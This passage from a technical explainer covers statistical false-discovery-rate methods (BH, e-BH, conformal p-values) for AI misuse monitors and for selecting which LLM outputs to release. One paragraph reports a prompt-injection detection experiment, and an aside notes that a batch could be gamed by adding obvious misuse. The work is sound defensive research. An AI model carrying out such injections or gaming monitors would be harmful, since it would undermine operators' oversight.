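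Their solution is to repeat the analysis with several random splits, average each case's e-values, and apply e-BH to the averages. P-values from different splits are much harder to combine without losing power, the share of outliers (here, cases of misuse) that a method catches.

A case that misses the cut-off in just one split can end up with too low an average to be flagged. If a case in the worked example had an e-value of 12.5 in nine splits and 0 in the tenth, its average would be 11.25, too low for a group of four flags. Bashari and colleagues therefore calculate the cut-off within each split using a stricter cap, typically a tenth of the final one. Fewer calibration cases reach a stricter cut-off, so the new cases that do reach it get larger e-values and can miss it in some splits while keeping a high enough average.

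They tested this on simulated batches of 1,000 cases, 10% of them outliers, with a cap of 10%. Averaging AdaDetect over ten splits made its flags more consistent. When the outliers were easy to spot, averaging also caught more of them, probably because nearly every split flagged the real outliers while the false flags varied from split to split. When the outliers were subtle, averaging caught fewer. On four real datasets, including one of credit card fraud, averaging caught about as many outliers as a single split and was far more consistent.

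Bashari and colleagues warn that the gain in stability may not be worth the loss of power when an operator expects few correct flags, as is usual with a misuse monitor. An operator whose monitor is an off-the-shelf language model may also have no training split to average over. However, the same method can combine different models, so an operator with several monitors could use it that way. In one experiment, Bashari and colleagues averaged five random forests and five support vector machines, two standard kinds of classifier, and caught more outliers by giving extra weight to the models that separated the scores best.

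### Choosing the cap after seeing the scores

An operator with enough reviewers for 50 flags a day might prefer to flag the 50 most suspicious exchanges and then find out what share of false flags to expect. BH, with its fixed cap, does not allow this. Zhu and Simeone (2026), in *Beyond Fixed False Discovery Rates*, make it possible with an e-value that does not depend on the cap:

E = new score ÷ average of the n calibration scores and the new score

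The scores must not be negative. This ratio averages exactly 1 across the n + 1 cases in the pool. A benign new case is equally likely to be any member of the pool, so its e-value also averages 1.

Suppose 99 calibration scores have an average of 1 and a new case scores 20. The average of all 100 scores is 1.19, so the new case's e-value is 20 ÷ 1.19, or about 16.8. If this is the fourth-highest e-value among ten new cases, the operator can flag four cases and declare a level of 10 ÷ (4 × 16.8), or about 15%. The declared level is the lowest cap at which e-BH would flag all four. The operator can calculate this level for every possible number of flags and then choose how many cases to flag.

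Dividing both sides of the inequality in the e-BH proof by α shows why this is allowed. The right-hand side becomes the sum of the benign e-values divided by m, which doesn't depend on α. The inequality therefore holds for every level at once, including one chosen after seeing the data, and the ratio of the actual false-flag share to the declared level is at most 1 on average. The cut-off e-values in the previous example don't work here, because their cut-off depends on the cap.

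A limit on the average ratio does not limit the false-flag share at each declared level. If an operator declares 10% on some days and 40% on others, the false-flag share can average more than 10% on the 10% days, as long as the ratio is low enough on the 40% days. Zhu and Simeone show that, to a first approximation, the FDR is no higher than the average declared level.

They compared their method with three alternatives on job placement records and sensor readings. Reporting the BH level after choosing the number of flags was unreliable, with an average ratio above 1. Choosing the level on half of the calibration data was reliable but too cautious, as was using a bound designed to hold for all possible flagged sets at once. Their method had the average ratio closest to 1 and always met the required minimum number of flags. On the sensor readings, that minimum was 10% of the batch, far more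 than a misuse monitor would normally flag.

One weakness of these e-values is that they depend on the size of the scores, not only their order. On the real datasets, Zhu and Simeone raised the model's predicted odds to the 50th power to separate the promising cases from the rest. With a score this steep, one benign calibration case with an extreme value could dominate the average and shrink every new e-value.

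The score ratio also helps with repeated prompts. Because it compares each new case only with the calibration set, the new cases can depend on one another in any way, as long as each benign case is exchangeable with the calibration cases. For example, the guarantee would still hold if a user sent nearly the same harmless prompt 50 times, provided each prompt on its own met that condition. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) introduces risk-adjusted e-values, which extend the post-hoc method to graded harm.

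### Detection without splitting the data

Dividing the known benign cases between training and calibration is wasteful when there are only a few hundred. Lee and colleagues use all of them for both purposes. In the simplest version of their method, the operator trains one scoring model on the known benign cases and the new cases together, without labels to distinguish them. BH still works with the resulting p-values and flags the same cases as e-BH.

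A more flexible version trains a separate model for each new case. Training must treat that case and the known benign cases as interchangeable, but it can use the other new cases freely, such as to choose among candidate models. The p-values then come from different models and may no longer be positively dependent. Lee and colleagues give an example in which this pushes BH's false discovery rate above its cap. E-BH stays within the cap because each benign case's e-value still averages at most 1.

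They tested the flexible version on benign and malicious prompts from a study of prompt injection, in which an attacker writes text to override an AI system's instructions. Each run used 2,000 known benign prompts and 100 new prompts, 20 of them malicious. The 12 candidate models combined three ways of converting text into numbers with four outlier detectors. Over 1,000 runs at each cap from 10% to 40%, the method generally caught more malicious prompts than the best single model that split the data, even when they picked that model with hindsight. It did about as well as BH on the same p-values, although BH has no guarantee when used this way.

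The result is encouraging for an operator with few labelled cases, but the batch had only 100 prompts, and one in five was malicious. Training a separate model for each of a million exchanges would be impractical.

### The loss of power, and how to recover some of it

*Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) reports that the FDR of e-BH is often much lower than the cap, which means e-BH could have flagged more cases. The proof shows that the FDR equals the cap only if every benign case is either unflagged with an e-value of 0 or flagged with an e-value of exactly m/(αR). The cut-off e-values in the worked example meet this condition, but score ratios do not, because they give even ordinary benign cases positive e-values, which use up part of the error budget without producing flags.

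Conditional calibration, the remedy in that paper, recovers some of the unused budget. In the conformal setting, Lee and colleagues pool the known benign cases with one new case and ignore which one is new. If the new case is benign, each of the n + 1 cases is equally likely to be the new one. This lets them calculate how much of the budget e-BH leaves unused on average, and raise the e-value if some is left. With the boosted e-values, e-BH always flags everything it flagged before. Lee and colleagues used this version in the prompt experiment.

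*Bringing Closure to False Discovery Rate Control* takes a more general approach, called e-closure, which considers every possible set of benign cases instead of comparing each e-value with a fixed bar. In the version that improves e-BH, the operator may flag a group of cases if, for every such set, the share of false flags would be at most α times the set's average e-value. One of these sets is the true one, and its average e-value has an expected value of at most 1, so the FDR is at most α.

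Suppose there are two cases, with e-values of 8 and 3, and the cap is 20%. E-BH flags neither, since one flag needs an e-value of 10 and two flags need e-values of at least 5. Closed e-BH flags both:

| Cases assumed benign | False-flag share if both are flagged | Limit (20% × average e-value) |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 100% | 110% |
| Only the first | 50% | 160% |
| Only the second | 50% | 60% |

After seeing the data, the operator can also choose any one of the groups that pass this test and flag the cases in it. The paper proves that every method that controls the FDR is a form of e-closure. It also uses the principle to improve the version of BH that corrects for worst-case dependence. With the FDR capped at 5%, the improved version made between 5% and 33% more discoveries on five of six datasets, and the same number on the sixth. Goeman's improvement of BH also follows from this principle,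 and *A Uniform Improvement of the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure via e-Closure* (2026) presents it as closed BH.

Such improvements have a limit. Sun and Wang (2026), in *Admissibility and Complete Classes for False Discovery Rate Control with E-values*, prove that closed e-BH is admissible at any cap below 50%, meaning that no other valid procedure always flags at least the same cases and sometimes more. The result covers procedures that must work for arbitrary e-values, so it does not rule out gains from knowing how the e-values arose, as in conditional calibration. It also does not apply to BH with p-values.

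Randomisation can also increase power. In *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure*, Bai and Ramdas (2026) start from a version of e-BH that divides every e-value by the same random number between 0 and 1, then use the error budget this leaves over. Of the eight procedures in their simulations, a variant based on closed e-BH had the highest power in nearly every setting. However, the flags depend partly on a random draw, so two runs on the same traffic can flag different people, an outcome Bashari and colleagues set out to avoid.

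## How much data and accuracy does the limit need when misuse is rare?

With n benign calibration cases, no conformal p-value can be lower than 1/(n + 1), while BH's limit for the k-th lowest of m p-values is αk/m. BH can therefore flag k cases only if

n + 1 ≥ m ÷ (αk)

The same requirement applies to e-BH with the cut-off and score-ratio e-values, because neither kind can exceed n + 1.

In the running example, a 10% cap allows 89 flags, nine of them false, and requires a false-positive rate of about one in 112,000. The operator also needs at least 1,000,000 ÷ (0.1 × 89), or about 112,000, benign calibration cases. The numbers match because with fewer cases, the operator could not show that benign cases score that high so rarely.

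When the calibration set is too small, BH flags either a large group or nothing, as *Smoothed Conformal Testing with Small Calibration Sets* points out. With 10,000 calibration cases, BH would have to flag at least 1,000 of the million exchanges to flag any. On average, only about 100 benign exchanges would outscore the whole calibration set, and there are just 100 misuse cases, so BH would almost always flag nothing. Jin and Candès had a similar problem in their HIV drug experiment. They cut the batch to 1,000 molecules because the Bonferroni limit for a larger batch would have been lower than any p-value their data could produce.

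Even 112,000 calibration cases may not be enough. Suppose the 80 misuse cases outscore every benign exchange. BH flags nothing unless at least 89 new cases score above the highest calibration score, so at least nine benign exchanges must score above it too. That happens in only about 38% of batches. With 125,000 calibration cases, the 80 misuse cases would be enough by themselves.

To study this requirement, Mary and Roquain compared BH on conformal p-values with an ideal version that knows the exact distribution of benign scores. They proved that BH comes close to the ideal version's power when n is well above m/(αk), where k is the number of cases the ideal version would reliably detect. In their simulations, power improved once n reached about m/(αk). They also proved that when the calibration set is much smaller than the batch, no method can match the ideal version on both false discoveries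 and power for every distribution of scores. Their galaxy search made 105 detections at a 20% cap, which required about 157,000 calibration readings, and they had 2.3 million.

If the million exchanges contain a single misuse case, flagging it alone requires about ten million calibration cases, and it must score higher than all of them. At five minutes a case, labelling them would take more than 800,000 hours. Marandon and colleagues recommend a calibration set as large as the batch when the operator has enough data. With a set that size and a 10% cap, BH would flag either at least ten cases or none, which suits the running example but not a single misuse case.

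### Labelling only the top of the calibration set

The operator needs to label the calibration set even though 99.99% of the traffic is benign, because the remaining 0.01% tends to have the highest scores, which determine whether BH flags anything. An unlabelled sample of the same traffic contains misuse in the same proportion as the new batch. Misuse scores in the batch are then not unusual compared with the calibration scores, and BH flags something in at most 10% of batches, however large the calibration set is.

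Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, propose labelling only the highest-scoring calibration cases and removing the outliers among them. They tested this on six image datasets with a target false-positive rate of 1%, when 3% of the calibration cases were outliers:

| Calibration set | False-positive rate | Outliers caught, relative to no cleaning |
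|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 0.5% | 1.0 |
| Top 50 labelled, outliers removed | 1.0% | 1.5 |
| Top 3% removed without labelling | 2.7% | 2.8 |
| 50 random cases labelled, only the benign ones kept | 0% | 0 |

Removing the top cases without labelling them caught the most outliers, but it also discarded high-scoring benign cases, so the false-positive rate was nearly three times the target. Using the small clean set produced no flags because, with at most 50 cases, no p-value could be as low as 1%.

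Bashari and colleagues prove that their method is approximately valid for a single test if the number of labels is at most the target rate times (n + 1), where n is the number of calibration cases. At a target rate of one in 112,000, that allows about one label per 112,000 calibration cases. That many cases would include about nine high-scoring misuse cases, so the proof does not cover labelling enough of them to be useful here.

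Labelling further down the ranking should still work in practice. If reviewers check every calibration case above some fixed score and remove the misuse, the count of benign cases above any higher score is correct. The misuse left lower down only makes the denominator of the p-value slightly too large. In a sample of a million exchanges, a monitor good enough for the 10% cap would score about 90 above its threshold. Labelling the top 1,000 would leave a wide margin and take 83 hours, compared with 83,000 for the whole sample. Reviewers would have to be careful, because each benign case they removed by mistake would make new benign cases look more suspicious.

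### Why more data cannot replace accuracy

A large calibration set measures the monitor's false-positive rate more precisely but does nothing to lower it. To stay within a cap of α, the monitor needs a threshold at which

catch rate ÷ FPR ≥ (benign cases ÷ misuse cases) × (1 − α) ÷ α

In the running example, a 10% cap requires a ratio of about 90,000, but the monitor's original threshold gives only 800.

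Raising the threshold helps only if it removes a larger share of the flagged benign cases than of the flagged misuse cases. It may not, because a security course and a real attack might involve the same malware and get equally high scores. A monitor that returns only a few distinct scores may also have no higher threshold available.

*On the performance of FDR control* (Chi, 2007) shows that when the ratio stops rising, BH has a critical cap. Below that cap, the number of correct flags stays bounded as the batch grows, even though the number of misuse cases keeps increasing. Lowering the cap further makes flags rarer but not more accurate.

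Suppose the ratio in the running example stays at 800 however high the threshold goes. By Chi's formulas, the critical cap is then about 93%. If the operator sets a 10% cap and knows the distribution of benign scores exactly, BH flags nothing in about 89% of batches. In the other 11% it typically flags one or two cases, and about 93% of those flags are wrong. A batch with no flags counts as having a false-flag share of zero, so the average share is 10% and the guarantee holds. If the calibration set were too small, BH would never flag anything and the FDR would be zero. An operator could truthfully say that such a monitor meets its cap, although it catches almost no misuse.

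Randomised p-values remove the lower limit of 1/(n + 1) by spreading tied ranks over a range, but they don't solve this problem. If 80 misuse cases and 100 benign ones outscore all 10,000 calibration cases, the formulas in *Smoothed Conformal Testing with Small Calibration Sets* give BH with randomised p-values an 18% chance of flagging anything. When it does, it usually flags one or two cases drawn at random from the 180. The paper concludes that randomisation does not generally replace a larger calibration set.

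A better score can help. Marandon and colleagues show that the best score is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more common an exchange is among misuse than among benign traffic. No other score catches more misuse at the same ratio of expected false flags to expected flags. The classifier in AdaDetect can approximate the likelihood ratio, but the operator has to set aside benign cases to train it. Even the best score cannot separate two identical exchanges, one from a penetration tester and one from a criminal, unless the monitor has other information about the users.

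### Filtering before testing

An operator can also reduce the batch before running the monitor, for instance by testing only exchanges about computer security. Suppose a filter that takes little compute passes 1% of benign exchanges and 90 of the 100 misuse cases. Benign cases then outnumber misuse cases by about 111 to one instead of 10,000 to one. If the monitor catches 72 of the 90, the 10% cap allows eight false flags among about 10,000 benign cases. This requires a false-positive rate of one in 1,250 on the filtered traffic and about 1,260 calibration cases.

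Those calibration cases must have passed the same filter, so the operator has to start with about 126,000 benign exchanges. Reviewers and the monitor then have to process only the 1% that pass. The filter and monitor together still have to flag no more than about one benign exchange in 125,000. The filter helps by removing the other 99%, but the benign exchanges it passes are probably the hardest for the monitor to distinguish from misuse. The ten misuse cases the filter drops are never flagged, and the FDR does not include missed cases.

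Filtering by the monitor's own score alone brings no such gain. Keeping only the top 1% of both the new and the calibration cases makes the batch 100 times smaller but every remaining p-value about 100 times larger, so BH flags essentially the same cases.

Wang, Huo and colleagues prove in *Conformalized Multiple Testing after Data-dependent Selection* that BH still keeps the false discovery rate under its cap after filtering if three conditions hold. The cases must be independent draws from the same distribution, the operator must apply the same filter to the calibration set, and the filter must be stable. A filter is stable if moving any one selected case to the calibration set, or replacing it with a fixed value, never changes which other cases pass.

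A fixed rule and a rule that picks the 10,000 highest-ranked exchanges in the batch both meet the stability condition. Passing every exchange that ranks above the batch average violates it, because each exchange affects the average and so can change which calibration cases pass. Wang and colleagues adjusted the p-values for such filters and found that BH still performed well in their experiments, but the guarantee requires a version of e-BH for these filters.

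Using an unfiltered calibration set can push the FDR above the cap. Wang and colleagues tested this on four real datasets with a 10% cap, filtering each batch on one feature of the data. With unfiltered calibration cases, the FDR was 12.6% for credit card fraud and 24.8% for a dataset on abalone, a kind of shellfish. Filtering the calibration cases to match lowered it to 8.9% and 6.7%. The share of target cases found fell only slightly on the fraud data, from 86.7% to 85.9%, but dropped from 52% to 11% on the abalone data. A misuse filter that selects suspicious topics would probably cause a similar problem with unfiltered calibration cases, since benign exchanges about malware tend to score higher than benign exchanges in general.

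### Looser caps, smaller batches and side information

Loosening the cap reduces both requirements at once. For the running example, with 80 correct flags in a million exchanges:

| Cap | False flags allowed | Highest FPR | Calibration cases | Calibration cases to flag one case alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 | 1 in 237,000 | 237,000 | 20 million |
| 10% | 9 | 1 in 112,000 | 112,000 | 10 million |
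| 20% | 20 | 1 in 50,000 | 50,000 | 5 million |
| 50% | 80 | 1 in 12,500 | 12,500 | 2 million |

Whether a 50% cap is acceptable depends on what happens after a flag. A company might well accept spending about 13 hours reviewing 160 flags, with half of that time going to harmless exchanges. But if each flag led to an automatic ban, half of the bans would be wrong.

Storey's correction also loosens the limits, but only slightly when misuse is rare. If one case in 10,000 is misuse, even an operator who knew the benign share exactly could run BH at only 10.001% instead of 10%.

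Smaller batches are less useful than the formula suggests. If misuse is evenly spread, splitting a batch reduces k along with m, and the requirement hardly changes. Splitting does seem to help with a lone misuse case. If the operator divides the million exchanges into 100 batches of 10,000, flagging that case takes about 100,000 calibration cases instead of ten million. But each of the 99 entirely benign batches then has a 10% chance of producing a false flag, so the operator should expect about ten false flags for one correct one. The cap holds on average across the batches, yet about 90% of all the flags are wrong. (Methods for endless streams of traffic avoid this by tightening the limit on later tests, which makes each flag harder to reach.)

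Operators may also know when or where misuse tends to cluster. In *Structure-Adaptive Conformal Inference for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Testing*, Sun, Sun and Zhao (2026) divide each p-value by a weight that is higher in groups, places or periods where outliers seem more common, which makes cases there easier to flag. To keep the FDR within the cap, they pair every new case with a known benign case and give both the same weight. They estimate the number of false flags by counting the pairs in which the benign case looks more suspicious.

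This requires an extra set of benign cases as large as the batch, or another million in the running example. Like the conformal p-value, the estimate also adds 1 to the count, so under a 10% cap the method must flag at least ten cases or none. It could help an operator find a cluster of attacks, but not one isolated misuse case in a million exchanges.

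## What does the limit promise to one flagged user or on one day?

A monitor could flag nobody on nine days in ten and flag one innocent user on the tenth. The false-flag share is zero on the days without flags and 100% on the tenth, so the FDR, which is the average share, is 10% even though every flag is wrong.

Xiang, Soloff and Fithian (2025), in *A frequentist local false discovery rate*, compare the FDR with two measures that would expose this monitor. The positive FDR (pFDR) is the average false-flag share over only those batches with at least one flag. The marginal FDR (mFDR) is the expected number of false flags divided by the expected number of flags. Three hypothetical monitors, all with an FDR of 10%, show how far apart the measures can be:

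| Ten typical days | FDR | pFDR | mFDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine with no flags, one with 1 false flag | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| Nine with 1 correct flag each, one with 100 false flags | 10% | 10% | 92% |
| Nine with 100 correct flags each, one with 1 false flag | 10% | 10% | 0.1% |

A company that wants to know what share of last year's bans were wrong needs something like the mFDR, which weights every flag equally, rather than the FDR, which weights every day equally.

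On entirely benign traffic every flag is false, so both alternatives are 100% for any rule that ever flags anything, and no such rule can cap them at a lower level. However, the FDR equals the pFDR times the probability of raising at least one flag, so an operator can roughly bound the pFDR by dividing the FDR cap by the share of days with flags. With a 10% cap and flags on half of all days, the false-flag share on those days could average up to 20%.

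### One calibration set, many days

The FDR also averages over the calibration sets an operator might have drawn. Bates and colleagues describe a company that buys one expensive dataset and relies on it from then on. The guarantee holds on average across companies with different datasets, so it may not hold for a company whose own dataset is unlucky.

In the running example, suppose the operator has 125,000 benign calibration cases, and 80 misuse cases outscore every benign exchange. BH then nearly always flags exactly the exchanges that score above the highest calibration score. On average, this flags eight benign exchanges in the batch of a million. But the highest calibration score varies by chance, and in one calibration set in 20 it is so low that an average of 24 or more benign exchanges per batch score above it. With 24 benign exchanges flagged, about 23% of the flags are wrong.

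Drawing a new calibration set every day would average out this luck, but a company that keeps the unlucky set will have too many false flags day after day. With ten times as many calibration cases, equally bad luck would raise the share of flags that are false only to about 15%.

Bates and colleagues offer p-values with a stronger property. At a chosen confidence of, say, 95%, at least 95% of calibration sets produce p-values that are valid for all later batches. If cases are independent, these p-values are also independent of one another once the calibration set is fixed, so BH needs no special proof.

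These p-values are higher, so the monitor catches less misuse. An exchange that outscores all n calibration cases normally gets a p-value of about 1/n. At 95% confidence, the p-value must be at least about 3/n, because in one calibration set in 20, more than 3/n of benign exchanges outscore the whole set. The operator would need at least three times as many calibration cases to flag the same exchanges.

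### Bounds for the batch at hand

Even with these p-values, the FDR is an average over batches. Song and colleagues instead bound the false-flag share in the batch the operator actually has. If the operator flags every case with a p-value of at most t, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

false-flag share ≤ m × G(t) ÷ max(1, number of flags)

at every threshold t simultaneously. The function G(t) is an upper limit on the share of p-values at or below t when all m new cases are benign.

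The operator finds G by simulation. When benign cases are exchangeable and have no tied scores, their ranks follow the same distribution for every monitor. The operator can therefore draw n + m random numbers, treat the first n as calibration scores, and compute p-values for the rest. The operator repeats this many times and picks a curve that, in a fraction 1 − δ of the runs, stays above the simulated share of p-values at or below each threshold. A real batch also contains misuse, but replacing those cases with imaginary benign ones can only increase the number of benign cases with low p-values, so the limit still holds.

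In the earlier example with ten new cases and 99 calibration cases, BH with a 20% cap flagged four cases, with p-values up to 0.07. Suppose the operator had fixed a threshold of 0.07 in advance and wanted 90% confidence at that threshold alone. If all ten cases were benign, the chance that at most one had a p-value of 0.07 or less would be 84%, and the chance that at most two did would be 96%. The 90% bound is therefore two false flags out of four, or 50%. To be 90% confident that at most 20% of flags were false, the operator would have to use a threshold of 0.01, which flags one case instead of four.

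In the running example with 125,000 calibration cases, a typical batch has 88 flags, eight of them false. The 90% limit for exchanges above the highest calibration score is 19 false flags, or about 22% of the 88. A bound that covers all thresholds at once is usually looser at any one of them, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that theirs can be conservative at the threshold BH selects.

The operator gains the freedom to choose the threshold after seeing the results. Song and colleagues tested this on data about how strongly drugs bind to their targets, raising the BH cap in steps of five percentage points until it selected at least 5% of the cases. The final BH cap often understated the true share of false selections, while their bound consistently exceeded it. With a target confidence of 90%, the bound held at every threshold in 92 of 100 runs on the drug data and 96 of 100 simulations.

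The 90% accounts for chance variation in both the calibration set and the batch, so a company that reuses one calibration set can't count on the bound holding on nine days out of ten. With the unlucky set described above, there would be more than 19 false flags on most days.

### Why the weakest flags are wrong more often

Even if exactly 10% of the flags in a batch are wrong, a particular flagged user's chance of being innocent can be higher or lower than 10%. For example, a batch of 100 flags might have one false flag among the 80 highest-scoring and nine among the other 20. A user in the lower-scoring group would then have a 45% chance of being innocent.

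BH makes this pattern likely, because strong cases in a batch loosen the threshold for weak ones. Mostow and Xiang (2026), in *Adaptive procedures for boundary FDR control*, call this the "free-rider" problem. (Someone could also exploit it by adding obvious misuse to a batch on purpose.)

Soloff, Xiang and Fithian (2022), in *The edge of discovery*, simulated batches of 64 tests in which about a quarter of the effects were real. With a 20% cap, the discovery with the highest p-value was false more than half the time. In some settings, it was false more than 30% of the time even with a 5% cap.

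Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Boundary FDR Control under Arbitrary Dependence*, found the same in a search for genes that a cancer cell line needs to survive. With BH at 10%, nearly half of the 50 weakest discoveries were false. They also compared BH with two methods that limit the probability that the last discovery is false, a quantity called the boundary FDR. Over 100 random splits of the data, with each method set to 10%, the results were:

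| Method | Last discovery false | All discoveries false | Essential genes found |
|---|---|---|---|
| BH | 59% | 4.8% | 94.8% |
| Support line | 27% | 1.3% | 90.9% |
| Domino | 6% | 0.7% | 87.2% |

Protecting the weakest discovery reduced the share of essential genes found by four to eight percentage points. About half of the genes in this dataset were essential, so the reduction could be quite different for a monitor looking for rare misuse.

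### The local false discovery rate

The local false discovery rate is the probability that a case with a particular p-value is benign. By contrast, the FDR concerns all the cases at or below a threshold. If benign traffic alone should put two p-values in some narrow range and the batch has four there, the local rate in that range is about 50%. As a formula,

local false discovery rate at p = π₀ ÷ f(p)

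where π₀ is the benign share of the batch and f(p) is the density of all p-values near p, relative to an even spread from 0 to 1.

Soloff and colleagues use the local rate to decide which flags are worth raising. If a false flag does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, a flag is worth raising only when its local rate is at most 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. A batch in which 20% of flags are false would do as much harm as good, so an operator with these priorities should want an FDR well below 20%.

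The local rate needs more assumptions than the FDR cap. Soloff and colleagues assume that cases are independently benign with the same probability, that benign p-values are evenly spread, and that lower p-values are more common among misuse cases. Xiang and colleagues drop the first assumption by defining the rate as the expected number of benign cases at a given p-value divided by the expected number of all cases there. This ratio is the right probability that a case is benign for someone who knows only its p-value. A reviewer who also knows that the user is a toxicologist should compare the case with those of other toxicologists.

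In either version, the operator has to estimate how densely the p-values are packed near the threshold. This worked well in a simulation by Xiang and colleagues with 3,000 tests, 5% of them real effects. About a quarter of the cases with an estimated local rate near 25% were false, while cases that only just qualified at an FDR level of 25% were false about half the time. A monitor that raises 88 flags in a million exchanges has far fewer cases near its threshold to estimate from.

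The support line procedure, from Soloff and colleagues, avoids estimating the local rate directly. It sorts the p-values from lowest to highest and flags the first k, where k maximises

α × k ÷ m − (k-th lowest p-value)

An extra flag is worthwhile if it raises the p-value threshold by less than α/m. In the ten-case example with α at 20%, the procedure flags two cases instead of the four that BH flags, because the third p-value is 0.03 higher than the second, which exceeds the limit of 0.02. With α at 40%, it flags all four.

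If the p-values are independent and benign ones are exactly uniform, the boundary FDR is π₀ × α. Conformal p-values meet neither condition, because they share a calibration set and take only certain values. Zhang and colleagues found that even weak positive correlation could push the support line's boundary FDR above its limit, though they cite a 2026 extension of the support line to conformal outlier detection. Their own method, Domino, works however the p-values depend on one another. In its simplest form, it accepts a last flag only if, for every group of cases containing that flag, a joint test rejects the hypothesis that the whole group is benign.

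The boundary FDR also counts a batch without flags as having no error, so it doesn't solve the problem of quiet days. For the monitor that flags one innocent user every tenth day, the boundary FDR is 10%, the same as its FDR.

### What pooling hides

A company usually monitors several kinds of misuse at once. These hypothetical figures meet a 10% limit overall:

| Category | Flags | False flags | False-flag share |
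|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 900 | 27 | 3% |
| Cybersecurity | 100 | 73 | 73% |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |

The overall figure would badly mislead a security researcher who had been flagged. It can also mislead when groups differ by language, country or profession, as it did for racial groups in the data on criminal defendants that Rava and colleagues studied. A pooled false-positive rate can also hide differences between groups. In an agent-monitor test in Gao's *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), the pooled rate was 2.7%, but the rate in one group of tasks was 14.3%, based on only two false alarms.

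Separate caps would prevent this, but they can also reduce the number of correct flags. With 27 correct cybersecurity flags, a 10% cap allows only three false ones. If the monitor cannot distinguish a security course from a real attack, BH will usually flag nothing in that category, so the company will miss the 27 real cases.

Separate caps also need more calibration data. If the running example's traffic and its 80 correct flags split evenly across ten categories, each category has 100,000 exchanges and eight correct flags. Flagging those eight at a 10% cap takes about 125,000 calibration cases per category, or 1.25 million in total. A pooled cap needs only 125,000.

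Separate caps on each category also don't limit the overall share of false flags, just as capping each of many small batches does not. With a 10% cap on each of 20 categories, only one of which contains misuse, the other 19 could produce at least one false flag on 86% of days if they are independent. A 0.5% cap on each category would keep the overall FDR within 10%, because the overall false-flag share cannot exceed the sum of the categories' shares. However, it would multiply the calibration requirement by 20.

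### Messages, sessions and accounts

A false-flag rate also depends on whether the operator counts messages or sessions. If a monitor flags 5% of benign messages and the company acts on any session with a flagged message, a session of ten harmless messages has about a 40% chance of being flagged (1 − 0.95¹⁰), assuming the messages are independent. Gao gives the general formula, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ for n messages with a false-positive rate of p each. At 5% per message, that comes to 23% for five messages and 64% for 20.

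Messages in a session tend to resemble one another, so their false flags are probably not independent. The share of ten-message sessions with at least one false flag could then be anywhere from 5%, if the false flags all fall in the same sessions, to 50%, if no session has more than one.

The FDR also depends on whether we count messages or accounts. Suppose a monitor flags 100 messages and ten of the flags, or 10%, are false. If the 90 correct flags come from five attackers and the ten false ones each come from a different user, then ten of the 15 flagged accounts, or 67%, are innocent.

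A company that bans accounts should therefore give each account a single score, such as its highest message score, and compare it with the same score for known benign accounts. Each benign account then counts as one calibration case, so 10,000 messages from 200 accounts provide only 200 cases. Heavy users would still receive a disproportionate share of the false flags, because the highest of a thousand message scores tends to exceed the highest of ten.

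## Can the same methods limit the misuse that gets through?

A cap on false flags does not limit the misuse that a monitor fails to flag. To add such a limit, the operator can reverse the test and presume that every output is bad. The operator then releases only the outputs with enough evidence that they are good, and caps the expected share of bad outputs among those released. This works well for checking a model's answers, where errors are common, but poorly for misuse, which is rare.

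### Choosing which outputs to release

Gui, Jin and Ren (2024), in *Conformal Alignment*, applied this idea to language models that answer questions and write medical reports. They call an output "aligned" if it meets a chosen standard, such as agreement with a human expert. Their method uses Jin and Candès's selection set-up:

1. Collect prompts with reference answers, have the model answer them, and label each answer good or bad.
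2. Divide the labelled answers at random into a training set and a calibration set.
3. Use the training set to build a predictor of answer quality that does not need the reference answer.
4. For each new answer, count the bad calibration answers whose predicted quality is at least as high, add 1, and divide by the number of calibration answers plus 1.
5. Apply BH to these p-values and release the answers it selects.

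Suppose there are 599 calibration answers and 500 new ones. To release 250 of the new answers under a 5% cap, BH requires each of them to have a p-value of at most 0.05 × 250 ÷ 500, or 0.025. Since (1 + 14) ÷ 600 is 0.025, at most 14 bad calibration answers can have a predicted quality at least as high as the lowest among the 250.

Gui and colleagues tested this on trivia questions with two older models. Their predictor used signs of uncertainty, such as how much a model's answers varied when it was asked the same question 20 times. At a 5% cap, the method released about half of the correct answers from LLaMA-2-13B-chat but almost none from the weaker OPT-13B. The method needed only a few hundred labelled answers. They also asked each model how likely its own answer was to be correct, and released the answers it rated at 95% or more. This simpler rule exceeded the cap because the models were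 overconfident, and it released fewer correct answers.

In a second experiment, a model wrote reports on chest X-rays. A report counted as good if at least 12 of 14 software-extracted findings matched a radiologist's report. The cap held again, but a smaller share of the good reports passed. The guarantee applies to the software's labels, and Gui and colleagues note that a human might judge some reports differently.

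Other methods limit the error rate of the rule in use instead of the average share of errors per batch. *Selective Generation for Controllable Language Models* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2023) lets a model answer "I don't know" when it is uncertain. An answer counts as correct if it logically implies the reference answer, even if the wording differs. With a target error rate of 25% and 98% confidence, GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 73% of questions and got 16% of those wrong. Alpaca-7B, a weaker model, answered 32% and got 7% of those wrong.

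*COIN*, by Wang, Duan and colleagues, releases an answer only if the model's uncertainty is within a limit. For each candidate limit, it counts the wrong calibration answers that would pass and calculates an upper confidence bound on the true error rate. It then picks the loosest limit whose bound is within the target. On multiple-choice questions with a 15% target, COIN released 85% of one model's correct answers, 36 percentage points more than Conformal Alignment. However, Wang and colleagues gave a method zero credit in any trial where its error rate exceeded the target. Conformal Alignment caps only the average error rate, so it can exceed the target in many trials, and the scoring probably explains part of the gap.

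*Model-agnostic Selective Labeling with Provable Statistical Guarantees* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2025) presents Conformal Labeling, a method for choosing which of an AI model's labels to accept and which cases to leave to experts. On medical exam questions, with the false discovery rate capped at 10%, it accepted 55% of Llama-3.1-70B's answers, and 9.9% of those were wrong, compared with 28.9% of all the model's answers. The method ranks each new case only among the calibration cases the model got wrong, then raises BH's cap to allow for the share the model got right. The higher cap exactly offsets the smaller denominator in the p-values, so apart from random tie-breaking, the procedure is the same as BH with Conformal Alignment's p-values.

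An operator may also want outputs to meet several standards at once, such as being both safe and correct. *Multivariate Conformal Selection* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) extends the selection set-up to this case.

### Why the cap hardly restricts rare misuse

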